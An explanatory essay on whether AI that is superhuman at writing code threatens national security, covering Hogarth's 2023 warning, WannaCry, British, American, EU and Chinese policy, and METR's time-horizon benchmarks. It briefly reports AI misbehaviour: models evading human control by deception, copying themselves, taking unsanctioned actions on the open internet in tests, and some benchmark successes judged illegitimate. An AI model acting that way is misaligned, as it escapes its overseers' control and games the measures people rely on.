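# Frontier AI as a national security concern: what follows if AI becomes superhuman at writing code

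## What is the claim that code-writing AI threatens national security?

Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, can write working computer programs from a description in plain English. Since 2023, governments have asked whether this ability endangers national security. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, chaired the UK's Frontier AI Taskforce, a government research team with £100 million to study such models. In September 2023 he told the Financial Times that his team was paying most attention to "augmented national security risks", and he gave code-writing as an example. Electronic Specifier's *Government tech tsar warns of AI cyber threat to NHS* quotes him as saying that a huge number of people in technology were trying to build AI systems "superhuman at writing code", and that the technology was "getting better and better by the day". He considered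 this a danger because it "lowers the barriers to perpetrating some kind of cyber attack or cyber crime", Fox News reported.

To illustrate the scale of the threat, Hogarth pointed to WannaCry, ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) that spread around the world in May 2017 and hit Britain's National Health Service. The attack cost the NHS an estimated £92 million and led to 19,000 cancelled appointments. Press accounts, including Pinsent Masons' *Expert warns of cybercrime potential of 'hostile' AI*, also say he likened the threat to the Covid-19 pandemic. But when Hogarth said "It's just like pandemics", he was talking about the need for countries, including China, to work together on containing the threat, not about its size.

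How good the AI has to be at writing code is less settled than the word "superhuman" suggests. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) wrote in its first progress report, on 7 September 2023, that a system advancing towards "human ability at writing software" could increase cybersecurity threats. Its second report, published on 30 October (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023), changed the phrase to "expert ability" and left the rest of the sentence almost the same. Hogarth, who wrote both reports, gave no reason for the change. He may have made it because most people can't write software, which makes "human ability" an unclear standard.

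Both reports set a lower bar than the interview did, and both describe a threat that grows as AI approaches the bar. Superhuman code-writing, taken strictly, means writing software better than the best human programmers. A model can fall well short of that and still be faster or cheaper than a person, or available in thousands of copies at once. Hogarth's own reason, that AI lowers barriers, requires only modest ability, because even a cheap, competent assistant greatly helps somebody who cannot program. A superhuman one matters more to attackers who are already skilled, because it might find what no person would have found. The claim therefore has a weak form, that AI lets more people carry out attacks, and a strong form, that it makes new attacks possible, and evidence for the weak form does not establish the strong one.

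The word "augmented" implies that existing threats grow, though new kinds need not appear. In the UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, officials similarly judged that generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, code or images, was more likely to amplify existing risks than to create wholly new ones, though they expected the speed and scale of some threats to increase sharply. They also thought it "unlikely" that such AI would fully automate computer hacking by 2025, which on their scale means a probability of 25 to 35 per cent. Rob Joyce, then director of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency (NSA), had said something similar in April 2023. The essay *Chat Diplomacy* quotes his remarks that AI would not identify every unknown flaw in a program within the year, but would make the people who used it better and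 faster.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), citing *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* by Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), goes beyond amplification and allows that AI can change the risks of misuse in kind as well as in degree. Hogarth was inconsistent on this point. On 12 September, days before the interview appeared, he told the House of Lords that frontier AI was generating "novel national security challenges", according to the Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023). The distinction between amplified and new threats is blurry. If a small gang could mount in an afternoon an attack that once took a state agency years to prepare, the attack would be the same, but its victims could reasonably call it a new problem.

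### One flaw, from discovery to patch

The history of the flaw behind WannaCry is unusually well known, and most of the vocabulary of the subject comes up in it.

All large programs contain mistakes, and some of them matter for security. A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in how it is set up, that lets someone do something they shouldn't be able to do, such as take control of a stranger's computer. The security expert Schneier (2017) estimates in *WannaCry and Vulnerabilities* that Microsoft Windows alone contains hundreds, maybe more. The US government, most likely the NSA, found one of them some time before 2014 and gave it the code name EternalBlue. The NSA did not tell Microsoft. It had an exploit, which is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability, and according to the Washington Post, it used the flaw to gather intelligence for more than five years. During that time the flaw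 was a zero-day, a vulnerability that has no fix yet because the people who could fix it don't know about it.

Then a hacker group called the Shadow Brokers stole the NSA's tools. When the agency realised this, it warned Microsoft, which released a patch, a software change that removes a vulnerability, on 14 March 2017. The flaw was no longer a zero-day, and anyone who installed the patch was safe from it. The Shadow Brokers published the stolen tools. On 12 May, WannaCry, which used the stolen exploit, struck more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries.

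A patch protects only the machines it is installed on. NHS Digital, the health service's technology body, had sent alerts on 17 March and 28 April asking hospitals to install this one. *Investigation* (2017), by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, found that the Department of Health had no formal way to check whether they had done so. Every NHS organisation infected by WannaCry was running Windows without the patch, or a version too old to receive one. Some of the old versions were in MRI scanners, which hospitals could not update themselves. Before the attack, NHS Digital had inspected security at 88 of England's 236 NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services, and none had passed.

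WannaCry's makers did not need superhuman skill, because professionals at an intelligence agency had already found the flaw and written the exploit, and both were then stolen. A model that could do that work by itself would give any attacker such an exploit without a state having to develop and lose it first. This is the best reason to take Hogarth's comparison seriously. But a fix had been available for two months before the attack, and better code-writing alone would not have persuaded hospitals to install it.

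The NSA's silence also illustrates dual use, which means that a technology can serve both harmful and harmless ends. Knowledge of the flaw was equally useful for attack and for repair. Schneier writes that a government that discovers a vulnerability must either keep it secret and use it or report it and see it fixed. The Frontier AI Taskforce applied the term "dual use" to AI in general. The problem is acute with code, because a programmer who asks a model to find mistakes in a program may make exactly the same request as a thief. Developers therefore rely on safeguards such as training, filters and account checks to keep a model from helping with harmful requests.

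### Ordinary crime and national security

The Department of Health's *Securing cyber resilience in health and care* (2018) put the cost of WannaCry to the NHS at £92 million, which it called an approximate estimate. Nobody had systematically collected the costs at the time. Officials assumed that the NHS lost 1 per cent of a week's care, worth about £19 million, and added £73 million for computer support, nearly all of it for the clean-up in the following weeks. NHS England also estimated the number of cancelled appointments. It counted 6,912 and scaled this up to 19,494 using the usual ratio of follow-up visits to first ones.

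At least 80 trusts suffered disruption, but the ransomware locked only 34 of them out of their devices. Many of the others had shut down their own systems as a precaution, or shared systems with a trust that had. Five hospitals sent emergency patients elsewhere, and at least 139 people with suspected cancer had urgent appointments cancelled. NHS organisations reported no cases of harm to patients, and none paid the ransom. The disruption could have been worse if a security researcher had not found a way to switch WannaCry off on the first evening. WannaCry disrupted the health service for about a week, while the pandemic disrupted it for years, so a warning that mentions both covers a wide range of possible harm.

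British ministers have discussed cyberattacks on companies both as crime and as a matter of national security. In the speech *Cyber is a poster child for growth*, one minister called the attacks on the retailers M&S, the Co-op and Harrods "serious organised crime". In the *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026* (2026), another called the attack on Jaguar Land Rover criminality, but also said that the cyber security of British business is a matter of national security. A workable test is that an attack is no longer a matter for the police alone if a hostile state is responsible or if it halts something the country cannot do without. A gang that empties one company's bank account meets neither condition. WannaCry met the second because it disrupted the NHS, even though the NHS was not its specific target. Microsoft's *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* added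 that the attack had accidentally linked the two most serious threats on the internet, state action and organised crime.

Many smaller harms can also add up to harm on a national scale. A fraud that police could handle as a single case would become a national problem if it hit every household in the country. This is especially relevant to Hogarth's claim, because lower barriers would probably produce more attacks before they produced a single spectacular one.

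### The argument in five steps

Hogarth made his case in a few sentences to a newspaper. Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. AI becomes superhuman at writing code.
2. That skill carries over to attacking systems.
3. Hostile people or states can use it, or models act harmfully by themselves.
4. Defenders do not gain enough to offset it.
5. The resulting harm reaches national scale.

Each step in the argument can fail even if the others hold. In 2023 superhuman code-writing was a forecast, which Hogarth supported mostly by pointing to growth in computing power. He told the Communications and Digital Committee that the computing power available to a single model had grown by a factor of 100 million in a decade and might grow by up to another factor of a million in the next. He expected money to keep driving this growth, and said that investment in companies trying to build super-intelligent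 AI had risen from $20 million to $20 billion in a decade. The forecast would fail if more computing power stopped making models more skilled.

Even if AI becomes superhuman at writing code, writing a program is a different job from finding a way into someone else's. The two overlap, since both require understanding what code does, but an attacker also has to work on an unfamiliar network without its owners noticing. The UK government assessment drew a similar distinction, rating experiments in finding vulnerabilities and evading detection as much less mature than the use of AI to write deceptive emails.

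A dangerous skill must then reach someone who wants to do harm. Safeguards might prevent that, or a developer might keep its strongest model to itself. Hogarth doubted that any developer would stay ahead for long. He told the Lords that GPT-3 was the only model of its size when the American company OpenAI trained it, but that there were more than 100 by September 2023. He expected about ten models to match the newer GPT-4 by the middle of 2024. Some developers also release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run beyond the developer's control. A model that acts harmfully by itself would not need a hostile user. Hogarth did not raise this possibility in his published remarks to the Financial Times, but the Frontier AI Taskforce listed "loss of human control" among the four areas of risk it planned to demonstrate to governments in November 2023.

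Whether defenders keep up depends on how much AI helps them compared with attackers, so measuring attackers alone can't settle it. The officials who expected AI to strengthen attacks also expected it to improve digital defences. If models find flaws for software makers sooner than for thieves, better code-writing could leave everyone safer. But WannaCry suggests that the benefit also has to reach neglected equipment, such as a scanner that nobody has updated. Even if attackers gained more than defenders, the extra harm might be thefts and nuisances that a country can absorb, as it already absorbs much crime.

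The argument needs all five steps, so their probabilities multiply. If each step has an 80 per cent chance of being true given the earlier ones, the whole argument has about a 33 per cent chance (0.8 to the fifth power). These numbers are only an illustration, and they are a little unfair to Hogarth, because the weak form of his claim doesn't require superhuman ability. If the first step requires only a competent and cheap assistant, it is much easier to accept, and the overall probability rises.

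A government can also act on the argument without thinking it probable. In the Lords, Baroness Harding pressed Hogarth on why the taskforce had started with national security when the public had so many other worries about AI. He called it "a sequencing challenge". People working on frontier models had begun to point to dangers in cybersecurity and biosecurity, and he thought failing to get ahead of them could have serious consequences.

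## How have governments described the risk?

Hogarth spoke for a small research team. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ that helps organisations defend their computers, formally assesses cyber threats for Britain. Its officials were at first calmer than Hogarth, but by December 2026 they were warning that models might break into company networks without human help. American officials also changed how they described the risk, partly because AI improved and partly because the president changed.

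### Britain, 2024 to 2026

The NCSC published its first forecast on the subject, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, on 24 January 2024. It judged that AI would almost certainly increase the number of cyberattacks, and the damage they did, over the next two years. It expected this to come from improvements to existing methods. AI would help most with deception, such as writing fraudulent emails without the spelling mistakes that often expose them, and with identifying valuable information in stolen data.

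The analysts expected much less help with the skill Hogarth had in mind. They estimated the uplift for three groups of attackers, meaning how much AI would add to what each group could do without it. In making malicious software and exploits, they saw a "realistic possibility" of uplift for the most capable states, minimal uplift for organised criminals, and moderate uplift for novices, who started from a low base. They expected novices to get no uplift in moving from machine to machine inside a network. They thought more advanced uses were unlikely before 2025, and that only attackers with money, expertise and good training data would manage them.

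The NCSC based its assessment on the assumption that there would be no significant breakthrough during the period in "transformative AI", its term for systems advanced enough to transform society. It wrote that such a breakthrough could have significant implications for zero-day exploits. The assessment therefore did not really contradict Hogarth, because it more or less excluded the scenario he described.

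On 14 February 2025, before the NCSC's next forecast, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced that the AI Safety Institute, founded in 2023 to test frontier models, would become the AI Security Institute (AISI). In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) explained that the new name better reflected its focus on serious risks "with security implications", and listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. In its press release, his department, DSIT (2025), wrote of "bolstering our national security". The government still recognised the older concern about AI acting by itself. In a written statement to MPs, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), it acknowledged that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. "Security" now covered risks ranging from fraud to AI out of control,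 so the word alone gives little information about which risk is meant.

The second forecast, the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, followed on 7 May 2025 and this time focused on code. The analysts thought it highly likely that the most significant development would be AI that helps people find vulnerabilities and write exploits. Attackers were already exploiting flaws within days of disclosure, and AI would almost certainly shorten that time. The analysts saw only a remote chance that everyone would have AI for defence by 2027, so they predicted a "digital divide" between systems that kept pace and a large proportion that did not, a group that would have included the hospitals WannaCry hit.

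They still considered fully automated advanced attacks unlikely by 2027, and thought skilled people would have to stay involved. They also wrote that "technical surprise is likely", which is an unusual but sensible thing to include in a forecast.

In October 2025, Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, raised a different concern, that AI would show organisations how vulnerable they were and that they would lack the capacity to respond. The Independent's *AI will 'pain whole swathe of UK economy before providing net benefit'* quotes him predicting "quite a painful correction" for firms that could not use AI in their defence, after which the country would "net out in a far better situation". On this view, the danger lies in the transition and would pass, though some firms might fail first.

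In April 2026 the American company Anthropic revealed Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, and two British officials gave rather different accounts of what it meant. Dan Jarvis, the UK's security minister, told the CYBERUK conference on 22 April that AI was finding vulnerabilities in critical systems faster than any human team could patch them. He said that Mythos had found thousands of zero-days in testing, and critical flaws that experts and automated tools had missed for more than two decades. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said in the same month that AI was not yet a national security threat, because models were "not finding new attacks". According to Tabahriti (2026), writing for Reuters, Horne told the same conference that most of the gravest incidents now came "directly or indirectly" from nation states, although ransomware remained the most common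 danger to organisations.

The two men could both have been right. A model can find thousands of unknown flaws that are all of familiar kinds, and an attacker can exploit them in familiar ways. But an attack doesn't have to be new to threaten national security. WannaCry disrupted the NHS by exploiting a flaw that was already known.

Horne himself seems to have moved away from the test. In a speech on 3 November he warned of "an unprecedented rise in the number of cyber incidents". According to The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*, he still denied that AI had "invented new ways to attack us", but said attackers could now find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a scale that was once unimaginable. He had started from the same premise in April but reached a much less alarming conclusion. The NCSC's annual report, out the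 same day as the speech, told Britain to prepare for an AI-powered attack within two years on critical national infrastructure such as power, water and health services. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* reports that Horne blamed "years of technical debt", meaning old systems that nobody had fixed.

A month later the NCSC went further, after two OpenAI models broke into the hardest of AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing attacks, without help. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, responded on 1 December in NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks by themselves, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber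 range* (2026). He also expected open-weight models with comparable abilities during 2027. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes him denying that the test proved AI "can reliably compromise any hardened organization today", or that a model could evade a capable security team.

Haigh advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, which includes both of the NCSC's own forecasts. The test did not strictly disprove the second forecast, which said only "unlikely", and the simulated company had no defending staff. But the forecast's judgement that skilled people would have to stay involved is hard to reconcile with a test in which the models received only a goal. Horne's reason for calm in April has also weakened. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity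 test* (2026) reports that AISI found the models had done original security research, which it had not seen before. Whether this counts as "finding new attacks" depends on whether a new route into a single network is a new attack.

The same newspaper's account of the test includes a remark by Prime Minister Andy Burnham that the world had reached a "tipping point" on AI, which is easy to misread as a reference to hacking. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published on 30 November, the tipping point is the moment when AI can improve itself without human direction, in ways that people cannot fully understand or be sure of controlling. Burnham said the world was only approaching it. He relied on a letter from AISI, whose staff believed that AI's abilities could outrun people's ability to oversee them, but called themselves "highly uncertain", according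 to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. In the same appearance, he discussed cyberattacks as a separate problem, including a recent one on the Department for Work and Pensions that he suspected AI had assisted.

### The United States

President Biden gave the most concrete early definition of a dangerous model in Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023. He used the term "dual-use foundation model" for a large general-purpose model that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. For example, such a model might make it much easier for non-experts to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks through "automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation" against a wide range of targets, or evade human control by deception.

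The cyber example is more specific than Hogarth's because it refers to the harmful skill itself rather than code-writing in general. The order also covered models that someone could easily modify to have such skills. This matters for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can change it.

A year later, Biden added a second theme, that AI was an advantage for the United States to keep. In his national security memorandum on AI of 24 October 2024, he told agencies that the country should lead the world in developing safe AI, use it for national security, and help shape international rules for it. He also addressed the danger, directing the NSA to develop classified tests of how much models could speed up offensive cyber operations.

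Donald Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. Three days later he ordered agencies to remove barriers to American leadership in AI, and in July the White House published a plan against "red tape and onerous regulation", as Mondaq's *New Executive Order Shifts US AI Policy Toward National Security* recounts. For more than a year, his administration talked most about the danger of losing the lead. But in a short passage of the July plan on evaluating frontier models, it also warned that the most powerful systems might soon pose new national security risks in areas such as cyberattacks.

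Few government statements resembled that passage until Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* calls the order his administration's first action to directly confront the national security implications of advanced models. On 21 May he had cancelled the signing ceremony for an earlier version, after what Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, describes as an overnight pressure campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks. The draft was reportedly criticised as "just something doomers wanted", doomers being people who expect AI to end in catastrophe. Trump told reporters that "we're leading China, we're leading everybody" and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead. Less than two weeks later he signed a text that Lennett considers nearly identical.

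The order's opening section, which Magnolia Tribune's *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models* (2026) prints in full, shows the same tension. It opens with a refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". It then says that advanced AI makes the nation stronger but also introduces "new national security considerations that require coordinated action". The section never uses the word "risk". It mentions adversaries as thieves of American technology, and its stated aims are to harden computer systems against outside threats, protect American inventions and develop the country's own AI abilities.

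Trump's order is also narrower than Biden's. It defines a "covered frontier model" as one whose cyber abilities pass a threshold that officials set through classified tests, and the definition includes nothing like Biden's examples of weapons and loss of control. Because the threshold is secret, outsiders can't tell how capable a model must be before the American government considers it dangerous. But officials can measure models against the threshold and adjust that threshold as models improve, which they couldn't do with Biden's phrase "serious risk".

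### The Five Eyes statement

On 22 June 2026 the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a three-page joint warning, *The AI shift in cyber risk*. The agencies predict that frontier models will exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence. They follow this with the warning's most quoted line, "The timeline is not years, it is months." So the months are the time until models fundamentally change cyber security. The agencies set no date for any particular attack and published no evidence for their prediction.

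The agencies' advice was mostly standard. They told organisations to connect fewer systems to the internet, install patches faster, deal with software too old to be patched, limit who can reach important systems, and rehearse for a break-in. They acknowledged that these actions "are not new, but are now urgent". Reuters' *'Five Eyes' intelligence alliance warns* (2026) called the text light on details. Familiar advice is still consistent with a serious warning, because if AI lets attackers use old weaknesses faster, the right response is to fix those weaknesses faster.

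Reuters attributed the statement to the intelligence alliance, which might suggest that spy chiefs had signed it. They had not. It carries six signatures from five countries, all of them from officials who work on defending computers:

- Stephanie Crowe, head of the Australian Cyber Security Centre
- Rajiv Gupta, head of the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security
- Catriona Robinson, head of New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre
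- Richard Horne, chief executive of Britain's NCSC
- Nick Andersen, acting director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian systems
- David Imbordino, who runs the NSA's cyber security directorate and is not the head of the NSA

The copy on the American agency's own website, NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), has the same six names.

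The signatories were addressing company boards, so they called AI-driven cyber risk "a core business risk", appealed to market confidence and long-term value, and named no hostile state. The words "national security" appear only in the NSA's name. Jarvis had used those words about British business two months earlier, and Horne, who signed the statement, would name China, Russia and Iran in his November speech. The same officials evidently describe the same danger differently to executives and to the public.

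### The European Union and China

The EU's AI Act of 2024 uses the term "systemic risk", which it defines as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact may come from a model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and the harm must be able to spread widely through the products and services built on the model. Examples in the preamble include help with discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities, and models that make copies of themselves.

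The EU has a legal reason for describing the risk this way. Its treaties leave national security to the member states, and the AI Act excludes it. The EU therefore treats a danger that a British minister would call a threat to the nation as a hazard of a product on sale. So the duties fall on whoever supplies the model, and the same duties apply to American and French suppliers.

China's government has described the risk as one that all countries share. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, it called AI governance a common task for the whole world, asked countries to work together against misuse by terrorists and organised criminals, and wanted AI to remain under human control. It opposed "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to hold back other countries' development of AI. A Chinese standards committee made nearly the same point about cyberattacks as Hogarth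 had, writing in its AI Safety Governance Framework (2024) that AI could automate the search for vulnerabilities and lower the threshold for attacks.

China's appeal against rivalry serves its own interests. American controls on advanced chips hold back Chinese developers, so an end to "exclusive groups" would benefit China more than most countries. Horne considers China the state best placed to use AI against British infrastructure, though Beijing has repeatedly denied such accusations. But a self-interested claim can still be true, and in November 2023 China, the United States, Britain and the EU all signed the Bletchley Declaration, which expressed particular concern about frontier AI in cyber security and biotechnology. They agreed that the danger existed, but they disagreed then, and have since, about who poses it.

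### What each description leads a government to want

Officials in these countries have described at least five different problems: crime that AI makes easier, infrastructure too weak to withstand attack, rivalry between states, dependence on foreign models, and loss of human control. Most governments mention several at once, which makes it harder to see that the remedies differ and sometimes conflict.

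When officials say that AI lowers barriers, they are thinking mainly of criminals and novices. A government that sees the problem this way wants developers to stop their models from helping with attacks and police to catch people who get around the safeguards. Trump's order accordingly directed the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Such a government will also worry about open-weight models, on which safeguards have little effect. These measures do little to stop a foreign state that has its own models.

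The NCSC and its Five Eyes partners have mostly talked about resilience, the ability of hospitals, power companies and other organisations to withstand attacks and recover from them. An organisation that patches its systems is better off whoever the attacker is and however good AI gets, so nobody has to settle those questions first. But the work falls on the organisations, and they have had this advice for years. Haigh now wants them to deal with vulnerabilities "within hours, not days", and a hospital that left the WannaCry patch uninstalled for two months will not manage that just because the need is greater. A government that takes resilience seriously will probably end up paying for some of it or making it compulsory.

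If the main danger is instead that China gets ahead, then the goal is to achieve superhuman code-writing first. Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, spoke in May 2026 of a "narrowing window for the UK and allies to stay ahead", according to LBC's *AI is 'unstoppable force' that the UK must harness for good*. A government with this view wants light rules for its own developers, strong protection against theft of their models, and limits on what rivals can obtain. It may also want to keep some vulnerabilities secret, as the NSA did with EternalBlue, which would put its interests in direct conflict with those of the hospitals.

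Countries without leading developers of their own also worry about depending on foreign models for their defence. Jarvis argued in April 2026 that Britain could not secure the "central pillars of the UK state" with off-the-shelf products, and invited frontier companies to develop a national AI defence with the government. Keast-Butler announced in her lecture that GCHQ had drawn up a blueprint for one. In June the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to a version of Mythos, and the company had to disable it, Reuters reported. Britain wants assured access and abilities of its own, but the partnership Jarvis proposed may not provide them. OpenAI and Anthropic, the most prominent of the companies whose expansion in Britain he welcomed in the same speech, are American and answer first to the American government.

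Loss of control is the only one of the five concerns that doesn't require an enemy. Biden's third example and Burnham's tipping point are both of this kind. It had seemed the most speculative concern, but in August 2026, after models had taken unsanctioned actions on the open internet during tests, Whitehouse issued a statement for the NCSC calling for safeguards and real-time oversight from the outset. He warned that catching a problem afterwards would not be enough. A government with this concern wants outside experts to check the developers, and it wants other governments to do the same, because a system that escapes control in one country can do damage in another. Burnham therefore proposed an international agreement, to be called the Manchester Compact, for Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. China is a necessary partner on this concern, as it was in Hogarth's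 comparison with pandemics.

The sharpest conflict is between rivalry, which is a reason to hurry, and loss of control, which is a reason to slow down. A government that believes both risks are real has to decide which mistake would be worse. A smaller conflict is that denying foreigners access to models protects a lead but gives allies a reason to build their own, which adds to the number of countries with dangerous models. Another is that giving the strongest models to many defenders helps resilience but makes it more likely that a criminal gets hold of one.

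Some of the descriptions also depend much more than others on what AI can do. There would still be reason to patch hospital computers if AI never improved again, but Burnham fears systems that can build their own successors. Those successors would be at least partly software, so his fear depends on AI becoming about as good at writing code as Hogarth said it would.

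## How close is AI to superhuman code-writing?

Hogarth did not define "superhuman", and people who apply the word to code can mean four different things: that a model beats the best programmers on set problems, that it finishes long projects by itself, that it writes ordinary software faster or more cheaply than people do, or that it runs as thousands of copies at once. Only the first two are about skill, and even a mediocre model could run as thousands of copies.

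A widely used definition of superhuman coding comes from AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress that a small forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, published in April 2025. *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders*, the research behind the scenario's dates, defines a superhuman coder as a system that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, "while being much faster and cheaper".

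The word "any" makes this a demanding standard. A model that outperformed that engineer on 19 of 20 tasks would not meet it, but could still do most of what Hogarth feared. The group later adopted a different milestone, the Automated Coder. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines it as the point where an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A company could reach that point while its engineers were still better than AI at some things, because AI did so much more of the work.

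### Set problems

Contests give the clearest comparison, because people and models get the same problems and the same time. At the 2025 world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, the leading competition for university teams, the winning team solved eleven of the twelve problems in five hours. An OpenAI system solved all twelve within the same time limit.

Contest problems suit AI unusually well because a computer can check the answer at once. Developers improve their models by reinforcement learning, which rewards attempts that succeed. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that this method has driven the gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm. Contests also leave out deciding exactly what a program must do, which in ordinary work can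 take longer than writing it, and maintaining the program for years afterward.

### Long projects

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, has the best-known way of measuring how well they handle longer work. It reports a time horizon: the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, which goes as follows:

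1. METR collects more than a hundred self-contained tasks that a computer can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
2. It pays human experts to do most of them as quickly as they can. The geometric mean of their successful times is the task's length.
3. It gives a model the tools it needs, runs it six times on each task, and checks the results for cheating.
4. It fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the task's length.
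5. It reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent or 80 per cent.

The curve is logistic in the logarithm of the task's length. In symbols:

p(T) = 1 / (1 + (T/H)^β)

Here T is the time a human expert needs, H is the 50 per cent horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, the model succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks a quarter as long as H. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview comes close to this pattern. Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* gives its horizon as about 16 hours at 50 per cent success, and Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives it as 4 hours at 80 per cent.

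Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that a model works alone for two hours. The model's chance of success also varies from one two-hour task to another, rather than being 50% on each. METR reports that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

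Time horizons have grown exponentially, so a short formula projects them forward:

H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/d)

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's estimate of the horizon's doubling time since 2023 as 129 days, or about 4.2 months, with an uncertainty range of 104 to 158 days. At 4.2 months, a one-hour horizon would grow to about 7.2 hours in a year, or to between about 5 and 11 hours across the uncertainty range. At the seven-month doubling time that METR first reported, for 2019 to 2025, it would grow to only 3.3 hours.

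*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, could do tasks that took a programmer about 30 seconds. It puts GPT-4 at 4 minutes in March 2023, OpenAI's o1 at 40 minutes in December 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours in February 2026.

That last figure was already near the limit of what METR could measure. To measure a model, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones available. The estimate's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) calls the set of tasks "nearly saturated", and since May METR has warned that any measurement above 16 hours is unreliable. Human experts had timed only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours, and the other lengths were estimates, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). Metavert reports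 that reviewers found at least 16 per cent of the apparent successes on tasks of that length to be illegitimate.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's results with much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish is doubling every 3.6 months. At that pace, it grows tenfold in a year.

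METR also added tasks that call for judgement, and the models did badly at them. The models designed new tests of AI, but METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, Newsroom America reports.

Researchers disagree about how much a week-long horizon means. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are contrived and the sample of human experts is small and biased, so the results indicate almost nothing about real work. METR concedes much of this. Its experts start each task without knowing the code, like a new employee, and someone who already knew it would need less time. But "almost nothing" is an overstatement, because the same kind of test has separated weak models from strong ones for years, and programmers noticed the same improvements in their own work.

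In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Raising AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the older progress less impressive, but not the recent progress, because above 30 minutes difficulty rises with length much as METR assumed.

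### The same models at work

Developers' own records show much shorter horizons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 its agents, models that work through a task by themselves, succeeded at 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. These rates imply a 50 per cent horizon, as METR defines it, of perhaps two or three hours, compared with a working week on METR's own tasks. Success also varied by type of work, with agents succeeding 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

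Naam calculates that models can handle tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with 80 per cent success. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests. Estimates based on METR's tasks are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. This is partly because METR's experts were outsiders who worked slowly by a specialist's standards, but Naam thinks this explains at most a factor of ten.

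A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, and at METR's pace models would close it in less than two years. Naam's more serious claim is that horizons grow more slowly on real work than on tests, so the gap widens. If he is right, the error in a forecast based on METR's curve will grow each year. OpenAI has published less than a year of such data, which is limited evidence, but its success rates rose quickly over those months.

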